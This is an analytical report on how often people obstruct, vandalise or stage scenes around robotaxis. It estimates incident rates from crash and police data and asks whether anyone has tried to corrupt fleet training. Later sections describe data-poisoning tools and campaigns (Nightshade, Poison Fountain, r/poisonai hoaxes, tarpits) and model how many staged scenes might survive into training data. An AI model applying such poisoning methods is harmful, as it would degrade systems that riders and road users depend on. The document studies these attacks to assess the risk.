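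The worst known disruption to the Wuhan fleet was a malfunction on 31 March 2026, which stopped more than 100 Apollo Go cars in the streets, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Gioino (2026), in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, relays a Bloomberg report that the authorities then stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles. That would have pleased many taxi drivers, although the fleet's opponents had not caused the malfunction.

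### What the scenes cost and what they paid

The table compares the cases by effort and potential reward. It includes staged collisions between human drivers to show what this kind of fraud normally involves.

| Scene | Participants | Preparation | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass ordering of Waymos | 50 | Choosing a street and recruiting people | $5 each | Fun, then online attention |
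| Child dummies in front of Teslas | A funded campaign | Dummies, cars, filming and advertisements | Not known, but it included television advertising | Publicity for a ban |
| Painted wall in front of a Tesla | A YouTuber, probably with a crew | A wall, artificial rain and fog, two cars | Not known | A large audience |
| Blocking a Waymo to reach its rider | Two men | None apparent | A few minutes | A phone number, if she gave in |
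| Possible deliberate contact with a Waymo | One person in each case | None known | Risk of injury and prosecution | Possibly an injury payment |
| Staged collision with a human rideshare driver | At least four | Recruiting accomplices and finding a target | Risk of injury and felony charges | An insurance payment |

The mass ordering had the most participants, yet a student could afford to join. Money would probably not stop a motivated manipulator from staging simple scenes either. The more serious obstacle is repetition, because most of these people had no reason to do it again. The organiser of the prank had achieved his aim after one evening, and a video maker can stop after filming a suitable crash.

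Insurance fraud is different because each success pays. It also requires making a planned event look like an accident to someone who reviews it later, which the pranksters and video makers did not need to do. The California Department of Insurance (2026) announced a case in which investigators allege that a group of friends staged a crash with one another in June 2025, seven weeks after two of them had deliberately caused one with an innocent driver. If the allegations are true, this is closer to what corrupting a fleet's training data would require than anything people are known to have done to a robotaxi. But a fraudster finds out whether the insurer will pay, while someone manipulating training data would not get that feedback and would earn nothing unless somebody had hired them.

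## How often does interference happen, and how few people cause it?

Nobody appears to have published a complete count of how often people interfere with robotaxis. Regulators, police forces and Waymo each hold part of the record. The known cases suggest roughly one incident per million miles, but the true rate could easily be several times higher, because most incidents in which someone only blocks a car never enter a public record. A few people also account for many of the known incidents, so an average rate is a poor guide to any one city.

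### What leaves a record

Suppose that one evening a man stands in front of a robotaxi for five minutes, another throws eggs at one, a third slashes a tyre, and an angry driver reverses into one. The table shows where each incident would probably be recorded.

| Incident | Federal crash data | Police records | Operator's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the car | No, unless a crash follows | Only if somebody calls | Probably |
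| Someone throws eggs | Very unlikely | Sometimes | Probably |
| Someone slashes a tyre | Unclear | If the operator reports it | Almost certainly |
| A driver rams the car | Yes, if the crash is serious enough | Often | Almost certainly |

The federal data come from the Standing General Order (SGO), which applies when the automated system was on within 30 seconds of a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Standing in front of a car involves no impact, so it does not count as a crash. If another driver rear-ends the stopped robotaxi, the operator has to report that collision, but the person who caused the stop may appear only in the description.

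An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 narrowed the data further. A crash that only damages property now usually counts only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, although smaller amounts still count in some circumstances, such as when the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved. The Denver eggings averaged well below that threshold. Waymo put its cleaning costs at about $2,000 in total, which is less than $300 per incident even if it covered only the seven incidents Waymo reported to the police. It's also doubtful that a thrown egg counts as a crash.

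The amendment makes it hard to compare years. The new threshold could explain a drop in reported minor collisions after June 2025 even if people treat the cars the same way. Raw totals were misleading before then too. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) gave 130 crashes for roughly the first ten months of reporting and warned that the number of reports does not equal the number of incidents, because several companies may report the same crash and then update their reports.

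Intent is even harder to find. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists fields in the published data for the place, the road surface, the object the car hit and whether police investigated, but none for whether somebody hit the car on purpose. Any evidence of that would have to come from the written narrative, which companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

### Reading the narratives

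*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most careful independent reading of these narratives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released it in July 2026. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and updates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or were not really crashes, and two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

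The three researchers coded each narrative for the type of crash, whether the self-driving vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that 22% met or might meet the police-reporting standard. Their published categories don't separate deliberate acts from accidents, so a driver angrily reversing into a Waymo could be counted as an ordinary backing collision. They may also have excluded some vandalism as "not a crash".

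The study was about safety and did not set out to separate attacks from accidents, but it shows how laborious that would be. Teoh and colleagues call their method "unsustainable" as fleets grow, and the number of reports has since risen sharply. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an online tracker, listed 2,686 reports in September 2026. It gives each car's location, speed and automation status, but not the cause of the crash.

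No one seems to have published a count of attacks drawn from these reports. A researcher could start by searching the narratives for words such as "intentional", "vandal", "punched" and "kicked". Waymo has used the phrase "intentional contact" for suspicious crashes, so the search would find some of them. It would probably miss reports that describe only how the vehicles moved. In one narrative from November 2021, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, an SUV followed a Waymo closely through San Francisco, stopped after the Waymo's test driver did, and then reversed. The SUV's driver may have reversed out of anger or in order to park.

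The closest thing to a count of interference covers only serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports of 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In the one crash that appeared intentional, an SUV cut off a Waymo, backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, so the rate of apparently intentional crashes this serious was about 0.01 per million miles. With only one case, the true rate could be several times higher or much lower.

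That sample would include hardly any of the vandalism described in earlier sections, because slashing a tyre or painting a door doesn't set off an airbag. Other operators would be even harder to study this way. Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts the narratives in its reports entirely.

### Police, city and state figures

Police records include some incidents missing from the crash data, but there is no consistent series by year. The best-known figure is 21 attacks on Waymo vehicles in Chandler, Arizona, which Business Insider traces to the Arizona Republic's reading of police reports. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* places all of them in 2018, while 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* counts from 2017. The longer period is more likely to be right, since a Chandler detective also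 gave 2017 as the starting year.

Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* reported that the authorities had attended at least 20 Waymo incidents in Chandler in the 18 months to mid-2021. These included ordinary rear-end collisions as well as a man who punched a wing mirror and someone who threw an ice cream cone. Because this figure covers incidents of every kind, it and the earlier count of 21 attacks are not evidence of a steady rate.

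Many victims also avoid involving the police. Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars* describes police reports in which a man in a black car threw eggs at several Waymos and the backup drivers did not want officers to contact them. In San Francisco, two men blocked a woman's robotaxi while asking for her phone number. She never filed a report and, according to NBC Bay Area's *Customers raise complaints as Waymo robotaxis get vandalized*, did not think the police would do anything. Her case is public because she wrote about it online.

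Denver is a rare case where both the company's count of incidents and the number it reported to the police are known. Waymo reported seven of about 30 eggings, or 23%. If companies everywhere reported at that rate, the true total would be about four times the police figure. But one set of eggings is weak evidence for a general correction, since Waymo presumably reports every burned car but hardly any blocked ones.

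Cities and states add little data on how often people interfere with robotaxis. San Francisco has an online form, City of San Francisco's *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, where the public can report any incident they saw involving a driverless car. The city reviews the answers for data analysis but does not seem to publish totals. In 2023 its police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months, but these were cases of cars getting in the way of emergency crews, so the count does not measure public interference.

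California's crash reports leave out even more. The Frisc found that the state required them only for collisions during testing, while Waymo said most of its driving in California counted as commercial service. Waymo did not report a six-car crash that killed a man, though it did report running over a vacuum cleaner. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles was due to extend the rules to all self-driving operations in 2026, which should make the collision records more complete but probably won't add incidents in which people obstruct the cars with traffic cones.

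Waymo almost certainly has the best count of interference with its own cars. It told NBC Bay Area that incidents like these were "extremely rare" but gave no figure. Its public safety statistics don't provide one either, because their comparison with human drivers excludes cars hit while legally parked and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. These exclusions make sense for matching police data on human drivers, but they also remove some situations in which a vandal would find a robotaxi.

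### How far the cars drive

A count of incidents means little without knowing how many cars were available to attack. Mileage is the usual measure, and Waymo is the only large US operator that publishes it in detail. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that federal rules do not require companies to report mileage, so crash rates cannot be calculated for the others. Their interference rates cannot be calculated either, for the same reason.

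Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, which are miles driven with no human driver, whether or not anyone was riding. The table compares its totals for June 2026 and December 2025.

| Area | Million miles to December 2025 | Million miles to June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 23.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 29.2 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 10.3 |
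| Atlanta | Not listed | 8.6 | Up to 8.6 |
| Total | 170.7 | 271.3 | 100.6 |

More than a third of Waymo's total driverless miles therefore date from the first half of 2026. That averages about 3.9 million miles a week over 26 weeks. Some of Atlanta's miles may be older, because the December table did not include the city.

Stumpf, writing in December, says Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week in late 2026 and had driven more than 270 million in total. Both numbers may be out of date. The total matches Waymo's figure for June, and at 4 million miles a week the fleet would have reached about 360 million by December. Waymo had already reported over 4 million miles a week in February. If the fleet was driving more than that by the autumn, the national rates below are somewhat too high.

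### From counts to rates

The basic sum is simple:

rate = incidents ÷ millions of miles driven

One man in Denver caused about 30 incidents. If they took place over 12 weeks, at 4 million miles a week, the rate was 30 incidents in 48 million miles, or roughly 0.6 per million miles. Twelve weeks is the longest the period could reasonably be, because Waymo began offering rides there at some point in September and its investigator gave the police the figure of 30 before newspapers published it on 24 November. The rate would be 0.9 over eight weeks and about 1.3 over six.

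All of these figures divide one man's interference in a single city by the mileage of Waymo's national fleet. They are lower bounds on the national rate, because they leave out anyone else in the country who interfered with a Waymo that autumn. They also far understate the rate in Denver, because most of the miles were driven elsewhere.

If Waymo's Denver cars drive as much as its national average, the man caused nearly 19 incidents per million miles driven there. Waymo operates over 100 vehicles in Denver, according to Attack of the Fanboy. In February, the company's 3,000 cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 each, so 100 cars would drive about 1.6 million miles in 12 weeks. He caused about three incidents for every ten cars in Denver, or one for every hundred in the February national fleet.

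San Francisco in 2024 is a useful comparison because several separate cases are on record. Someone burned a car at Lunar New Year. Prosecutors alleged 17 tyre slashings in June. On 21 September, vandals spray-painted three cars, and later that month two men blocked a car because they wanted to talk to its passenger. By Waymo's figures, its driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles in the city that year, so these 22 incidents amount to 1.6 per million miles, or 0.4 without the tyre slashings.

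| Incidents | Count | Million miles | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver man, against the national fleet | About 30 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Denver man, against estimated Denver mileage | About 30 | 1.6 | 19 |
| San Francisco cases above, 2024 | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| The same without the alleged tyre slashings | 5 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Apparently deliberate crash with an injury or airbag | 1 | Over 100 | 0.01 |

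The estimate of about one incident per million miles comes from these figures. It includes only acts that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, and the San Francisco total is certainly incomplete. It also excludes the much milder behaviour of pedestrians who step out early because they know the car will stop, which could be hundreds of times more common without anyone counting it.

At one incident per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 200 incidents a year. With 3,000 cars, that is about one incident per car every 14 years, so Waymo can reasonably call incidents "extremely rare" for an individual car or rider. For the company as a whole, interference would be a routine problem. Waymo's cars have been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, so one man with eggs and cones may have interfered with the fleet about as often as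 its cars were in injury crashes.

### One man is not 30 people

Two cities could each have 30 incidents in a year, and the same rate per mile, even if 30 people each attacked one robotaxi in the first city and one person attacked 30 in the second. If one attacker in each city then lost interest and nothing else changed, the first city would have 29 incidents the next year and the second would have none.

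The difference also affects how much anyone can infer from the count. Statisticians usually model independent incidents with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. A count of 30 independent incidents would be consistent with a true average between about 20 and 43. Waymo uses this method to calculate the margins of error on its crash rates. It works reasonably well for crashes, because a driver's mistake in Phoenix does not make a driver in Austin more likely to make one.

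Thirty eggings by the same man are not independent, because he decided to go out again after the first. A better model counts people first and then how many incidents each one causes:

average incidents = average number of actors × average incidents per actor

variance = average number of actors × average of (incidents per actor)²

In the first city, an average year has 30 actors who each cause one incident, so the variance is 30 and a typical year differs from the average by five or six incidents. In the second, an average year has one actor who causes 30 incidents, so the variance is 1 × 30², or 900, and a typical year differs from the average by about 30. If such people turn up independently, at an average of one a year, there is a 37% chance that none will appear next year and an 8% chance that three or more will, causing at least 90 incidents.

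The Denver incidents show in detail how persistent one man was, but they count as only one observation for estimating how many such people there are, however many recordings Waymo has of him. One person in 48 million miles is a rate of about 0.02 per million miles. A count of one is statistically consistent with a true average of anywhere from almost zero to between five and six people over that distance, so the national number could be far smaller than this rate implies or several times larger.

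The alleged tyre slashings were even more concentrated. Waymo drove an average of about 37,000 driverless miles a day in San Francisco in 2024, so seventeen slashings in three days is a rate of about 150 per million miles. That is roughly 400 times the rate from the five other known cases that year. Extrapolating from those three days would have given more than 2,000 slashings a year.

In a third case, prosecutors charged a man with four acts of vandalism against Waymos in San Francisco over about six weeks in 2025. If the allegations and Waymo's matching of its Denver recordings are all correct, these three people account for about 51 incidents.

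Some of the same pattern appears in Chandler. In 2017 and 2018, one man threw rocks on four occasions, another harassed two Waymos from a PT Cruiser, and a third tried several times to force vans off the road with his Jeep. If police counted all of those among the 21 attacks, three men were responsible for at least eight. According to Jalopnik, the Jeep driver's wife also admitted that she "may have forced them to pull over" so that she could shout at them, which makes it harder to count the people responsible.

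Public records probably exaggerate this concentration. A person who attacks 17 cars gives the police 17 chances to identify a suspect, and newspapers are more likely to cover someone who repeatedly throws eggs at cars than someone who kicks one bumper. Most people who do it once remain unidentified, and many of their acts go unrecorded. Offenders in crowds are also hard to count. At least six Waymos suffered damage in Los Angeles in June 2025, but nobody knows how many people did it.

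It is fair to conclude that a few people can account for most of the recorded incidents in one city, but not that a few people cause most interference everywhere, because nobody has a complete list of incidents that identifies who caused each one.

### What makes the rate change

Fleet size is the most obvious influence on the number of incidents. Waymo recommends judging crashes by the rate per mile because a larger fleet will have more of them even if each car drives just as safely. A larger fleet also gives people more cars to attack, but it doesn't add to the number of people inclined to attack them in the same proportion. Once most people in a city have encountered the cars, incidents may grow more slowly than mileage.

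New cities could matter more. Each launch introduces the cars to people who have never had the chance to interfere with one, and a single determined person can produce a high rate while the local fleet is small. Denver's incidents began the same month as its rides. But Chandler police were still recording harassment four years after the vans arrived, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. The couple with the Jeep said their trouble with Waymo started when a van nearly hit their ten-year-old son. A larger fleet also creates more chances for that kind of grievance.

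Protests sometimes produce a sudden cluster of incidents. During the June 2025 protests against immigration raids, people in Los Angeles burned or damaged at least six Waymos. San Francisco also had many robotaxis and protests over the same raids, but Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo knew of only one case of vandalism there. The Los Angeles cars may have been attacked because they were parked near the crowd when it turned destructive.

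Publicity can reward interference. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024) describes the three taggings of 21 September. The first two took place about ten minutes apart on one block of Mission Street, and the third came less than 90 minutes after the first, a five-minute walk away. In the first two, at least two people vandalised the car while others filmed. One video, posted three days later, went viral. Three incidents so close together could easily be the work of a single group, though the article called tagging occupied robotaxis the "latest trend".

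### Do people copy each other?

The best evidence of a method spreading comes from the Week of Cone, when Safe Street Rebel used a video to show viewers how to disable a robotaxi, according to Taylor. That evidence doesn't include a count of people outside the group who saw the video and tried the method.

Cones have since appeared in Santa Monica's alleys, on Denver's streets and, according to prosecutors, on the sensors of a Waymo in San Francisco in 2025. The people responsible may have been imitating the San Francisco protest, but someone who had never heard of it could easily think of putting a cone in front of a car to stop it.

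Similar acts of interference are not necessarily imitation. The man in the black car was throwing eggs at Waymos in the Phoenix suburbs more than five years before the Denver incidents. Nothing connects the two men, and people threw eggs at cars long before self-driving cars existed.

To show imitation, a researcher would need to find a rise in one method soon after it received publicity, in places the publicity reached, and preferably among people who said where they got the idea. Denver could provide a test, because the eggings there received wide news coverage in November 2026. A rise in eggings elsewhere in the following weeks would be decent evidence of copying, provided operators published the figures.

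### Is anybody deterred?

Waymo now treats vandalism as a matter for the police and the courts. Just after another attack in Los Angeles, its co-chief executive said the company was "very focused on working with law enforcement" to pursue the people responsible (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). Her statement is not evidence that punishing vandals reduces vandalism.

Known cases give mixed evidence about whether cameras and criminal charges deter interference. San Francisco prosecutors announced the tyre-slashing charges in the summer of 2024, and the Mission Street taggings followed that September. Some taggers wore masks, so they may have worried about the cameras, but they still went ahead. CBS News reported that the man charged in 2025 was allegedly already on release in a case about another damaged Waymo, so an earlier arrest may have failed to stop him. But a person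 in crisis may be unusually hard to deter, so his case is a weak guide to how a protester or a bored teenager would respond.

Arrests and lawsuits may still have deterred some people, who would not appear in any record. There might have been ten taggings that September if Waymo's cameras had not already helped the police find a suspect.

Arresting a repeat actor can also reduce the number of incidents without deterring anyone else. The judge in the tyre-slashing case held the accused without bail. If the accused was responsible, that alone would have prevented further slashings, even if nobody else in San Francisco heard about it. Police could likewise end the known series of incidents in Denver by finding one man. A sharp fall in incidents afterwards would provide very little evidence about whether other people had become more cautious.

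Even with better data, deterrence would be difficult to measure. San Francisco's Waymos drove about 29 million miles in the first half of 2026. At 0.4 incidents per million miles, the lower of the two San Francisco rates, that is about 12 incidents in six months. Suppose a well-publicised conviction then halved the number to six. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, assuming incidents are independent. One new person attacking cars with a knife over three days could hide the effect completely.

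A convincing study would therefore have to follow several cities over a few years and count people who interfere for the first time separately from repeat acts by known people. Waymo's investigators have already matched recordings to make this distinction for Denver. If the company did the same nationally and published monthly totals, researchers could begin to test whether prosecution deters people from interfering for the first time.

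## Has anyone tried to change what the cars learn?

There seems to be no documented case of anyone staging street scenes to corrupt the training of robotaxis or driver-assistance cars such as Tesla's. A general web search and a news search found none, but neither systematically covered activist forums, court files, company disclosures or security reports, so they could have missed a case that appears only there.

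Activists' public statements and press accounts of court papers do not mention training either. Safe Street Rebel said openly that it opposed the expansion of robotaxis. In Santa Monica, Waymo used residents' group messages to argue that they had manufactured congestion, and the published accounts of those messages concern blocking cars. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes Waymo's two lawsuits over damaged cars. One concerns the San Francisco tyre slashings and alleges nearly $22,000 in damage to 19 cars, two more than the number of criminal counts. The other alleges that a man deliberately hit a Waymo twice with his Tesla, then posted false statements about the collision. If that is true, he may have wanted to influence what people believed about the crash, which would not require changing the software.

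The Dawn Project and Mark Rober both staged scenes for a Tesla to fail in, but they wanted footage of the failure, so their tests don't count as attempts to change what the cars learn either.

### The closest cases

Residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta came closer to trying to change what the cars learn. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* reports that up to 50 empty Waymos drove in between 6 and 7 one morning, turned round and left. Residents contacted Waymo but at first got no reply, and complaining to the state's transport department changed nothing. Somebody then put a plastic children's road sign at the entrance, hoping the cars would detect an obstruction and avoid the street. Eight cars went in anyway and got stuck trying to turn round.

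The residents wanted the fleet to stay away, and a data poisoner might want the same thing. But their plan required each car to react to the sign when it arrived, and nothing in the account suggests that they expected other cars to learn from it. Waymo apologised and said it had fixed the routing with its fleet partner. That fix could be made without retraining the cars, and the complaints or the viral videos may have prompted it more than the sign did.

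Gizmodo's *People Are Backflipping Off of Waymo's Robotaxis* describes several men climbing onto three stopped Waymos in San Francisco at about two in the morning, with one doing a backflip off a car while a crowd cheered. A veteran federal adviser on self-driving regulation warned that such stunts teach AI systems that crowds are aggressive, which would skew how the cars behave later. She was worried about a side effect, and the article does not suggest that anyone in the crowd intended it. She also assumes that the recordings would be used in training and would teach the cars that lesson, but the article offers no evidence of this.

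### What is finding nothing worth?

Suppose that researchers examine n episodes of interference and recognise none as an attempt to change what the fleet learns. Let s be the true share of attempts among such episodes, and d the fraction of attempts that the researchers would recognise. If the episodes are independent, the chance of recognising none is

(1 − s × d)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of s at which this chance falls to 5%. Any larger share would make finding nothing even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately

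s = 3 ÷ (n × d)

If researchers would recognise every attempt, d is 1 and the bound is 3/n, which is 1% for 300 episodes. But people who stage misleading scenes have good reason to hide their purpose, and researchers cannot tell it from a video of someone moving a cone. If they would recognise only one attempt in ten, the bound rises to 10%. That means the absence of known cases cannot rule out a share that high, not that a tenth of the episodes probably were attempts.

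The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent, but they aren't when one person is responsible for several. This affects estimates of motives as well as rates. For example, if the man in Denver had no interest in training data when he first threw eggs at a Waymo, he probably had none the thirtieth time.

The known cases add up to roughly 100 episodes but may involve only about 20 independent people or groups. They include the Denver eggings, the 19 tyre slashings alleged in Waymo's lawsuit, Chandler's 21 attacks, the six cars damaged in Los Angeles and at least two dozen conings in San Francisco. The estimate of 20 counts Safe Street Rebel and the Los Angeles crowd as one group each, and assumes that three men caused eight of the Chandler attacks.

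| Share of attempts that would be recognised | Bound from 300 independent episodes | Bound from 100 independent episodes | Bound from 20 independent people or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Half | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| One in ten | 10% | 30% | No useful limit |
| One in a hundred | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

In the last column, the bound applies to the share of people or groups who made an attempt. With 20 people or groups and a one-in-ten chance of recognising each attempt, the formula gives 150%, so finding no attempts doesn't rule out that all 20 made one. Someone who goes out 30 times gives the company and the police more chances to discover his purpose, which helps a little. But if he never tells anyone, the thirtieth recording may reveal as little about his purpose as the first.

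The bound also covers only the kind of episode that people notice and record. If a manipulator staged scenes that looked like ordinary traffic, they would not be among the n episodes, however large n was.

The share is probably much lower than these bounds, because many of the known people had an obvious aim that their actions served directly. This judgement is based on what people did and said, and the count of zero adds little to it.

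### Artists and anonymous engineers

Some people online do openly try to corrupt training data. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI. They used a language model to find 3,312 posts that shared, proposed or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. Of these, 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning. The researchers counted most posts about Nightshade, the best-known tool for poisoning images, in a separate category, so including them would raise the share.

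Nightshade, a program released in January 2024, changes the pixels of a picture in ways people barely notice. Artists run their pictures through it before posting them. A model trained on enough such pictures learns to match words with the wrong images, so a request for one thing may produce another. Nightshade's developers at the University of Chicago have said they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that AI companies have a reason to pay artists.

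People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days, but some may have downloaded it more than once, and others may never have posted an altered picture. The evidence of its effect is mostly experimental. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which fewer than 100 poisoned images corrupted a model's response to a particular prompt. They also cite later work in which simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakened this type of protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a countermeasure that estimates the alteration and subtracts it from the picture. None of this shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model, though an AI company might not announce such damage.

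Poison Fountain has a more hostile aim. It asks website owners to pass faulty material to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported its launch in January 2026. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies, but this is hard to check.

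Taking part requires little more than changing a website's settings. The service produces new text and code for each request. Between February and June 2026, its developer announced 11 new versions, which reached every participating site automatically. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples of its output by hand and found broken logic, false facts or misused programming tools in 68%.

The developer appears to do much of the project's work, and wrote 53.6% of the posts on its Reddit page whose author was known. The researchers concluded that this sort of data poisoning depends on a few developers who maintain a shared service, while most other participants promote, discuss or question it.

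It is also unclear how much of the material gets into training. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use, stored only 14 different documents from the Poison Fountain feed in the first half of 2026. The archive had no record of the one independent site that the researchers checked. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so they may have more.

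Filters might not keep Poison Fountain's code out of training data. Zhang and colleagues ran the code through a set of public training-data filters, and 93.6% survived, compared with 95% of ordinary code. The filters checked form more than accuracy. But the test assumed the code had reached the filters, and the researchers didn't train a model on what survived. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter, clean and review their datasets before training, and their private checks may be stricter than the public ones.

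Other website owners want to stop the crawlers or make them too expensive to run. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes iocaine, a program that feeds crawlers computer-generated nonsense. Programs of this kind, called tarpits, can also trap a crawler in an endless maze of pages. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a crawler finished an ordinary website after 395 requests, but after 1,500 requests to iocaine it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. A tarpit is the nearest online equivalent of a traffic cone because its main purpose is to waste the machine's time, whatever the machine learns.

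### Tricks with a visible result

Some attempts to mislead computer systems have worked quickly and in public. One came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group created in January 2026, whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed a false claim that the US president had died of rabies, a hoax that had circulated in the group.

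The group influenced an answer from DuckDuckGo's model, but there is no evidence that it changed what the model learned in training. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, so the search tool seems to have found the story online and summarised it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the claim, which probably gives the wrong impression of how the trick worked. DuckDuckGo said that it had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result.

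A reporter succeeded even faster. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the reporter's account of spending 20 minutes writing a false article about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, the chatbots had probably looked up the article rather than been trained on it, since companies do not normally retrain such large models overnight.

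The best-known trick on a road also used live data. In early 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart through the city with 99 second-hand phones running Google Maps. By his account, the service took the slow-moving phones for a queue of cars and coloured nearly empty streets red, which could send drivers elsewhere. He presented it as an artwork about the power of digital maps. Apart from getting the phones, he mostly just had to walk, and he didn't need access to Google's systems. The video is the main evidence that the trick worked, and it doesn't show any lasting change to how Google estimates traffic.

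In all three cases, people could see on a screen whether the trick had worked. People who post Nightshade pictures or join Poison Fountain get no such confirmation, but they do it anyway. That weakens the argument that nobody would bother to poison training data without a visible reward.

### Would they do it in the street?

A staged street scene has the main disadvantages of both kinds of trick, because it takes effort each time and the person staging it cannot see whether the fleet has learned anything.

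| Act | Cost of one attempt | Risk of identification | When the person sees a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a picture altered with Nightshade | Free software and some computing time | Usually high if the artist signs the work, but with little to fear | Probably never |
| Sending crawlers to Poison Fountain | A change to a website's settings | Depends on whether the owner is public | Probably never |
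| Posting a hoax on r/poisonai | A few minutes | Low, behind a username | Within weeks, if a search tool repeats it |
| Faking a traffic jam with phones | 99 phones and a walk | The artist chose to publish his name | During the walk |
| Staging a scene to change fleet learning | An outing, perhaps with props or helpers | High, because the car is filming | Probably never |

The difference in effort grows with repetition, because a website owner can set up Poison Fountain once and leave it running for months, while someone in the street has to go out again for every recording. Even online, many more people talk about these tools than use them. Zhang and colleagues examined 465 discussion threads about nine anti-AI tools and found claims of use in only 57.

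Artists who use Nightshade object to companies training on their pictures, so corrupting the training is a direct response. Most people with a known grievance against robotaxis object to the cars' noise, competition for fares or presence on the street, and they can respond more directly by blocking a car or complaining to the city. The Chandler resident who refused to be Waymo's "real-world mistake" did object to the company learning on public roads, but that complaint is rare in the known cases.

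There may be a moral difference too. A false story about hot dogs is unlikely to kill anyone, but a robotaxi that has learned to drive dangerously could. Some people who would happily post the story wouldn't tamper with what the cars learn. Poison Fountain's supporters might, since they already want to damage machine intelligence and a robotaxi is one of its most visible forms.

The main reason to expect change is that protesters learn from one another. Safe Street Rebel spread the idea of coning with just one video, and r/poisonai attracted tens of thousands of followers within months. Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to older forms of sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery, and asks whether it is a new kind of civil disobedience. Someone who accepts that comparison for chatbots could easily extend it to cars. News coverage of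 the adviser's warning about backflips has also publicized the idea, correct or not, that stunts teach robotaxis.

A published success could therefore matter more than the present lack of cases. If a researcher or an activist showed that a few staged scenes had changed how a fleet drove, others would have a reason to try and would know what result to look for. But the operator could read the same account and search its recordings for similar scenes. Anyone who had staged one in front of a robotaxi would already be on camera, so they couldn't start again under a new identity as easily as someone who posts under a username.

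## Could scenes like these change a fleet's behaviour?

No attempt to corrupt a fleet's training is publicly known, but the known cases of interference give some idea of how many people might try and how long they would keep going. A staged scene could change a fleet's behaviour through training, if the software learns from a recording of it. It could also lead the company's engineers, lawyers or managers to change where or how the cars drive. There are only estimates of the effect on training, but Waymo has changed its service several times after incidents.

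### How many staged examples would survive?

Before the software can learn from a staged scene, the company has to keep the recording, select it for training and attach a label, which describes what happened or what the car should have done. A rough estimate multiplies the number of scenes by the chance of getting through each stage:

expected surviving examples = actors × scenes per actor × chance of being kept × chance of being selected × chance that the label teaches the intended lesson

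Waymo doesn't publish these three chances. If a company kept half of the recordings, selected a tenth of those, and gave a tenth of the selected ones a label that teaches what the manipulator wanted, one scene in 200 would pass all three steps.

Someone who staged 30 scenes, about as many incidents as Waymo attributes to the man in Denver, could expect this many surviving examples:

30 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

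He would have about an 86% chance of contributing nothing at all. If 50 people each staged five scenes a week for ten weeks, they would stage 2,500 scenes between them:

2,500 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 12.5

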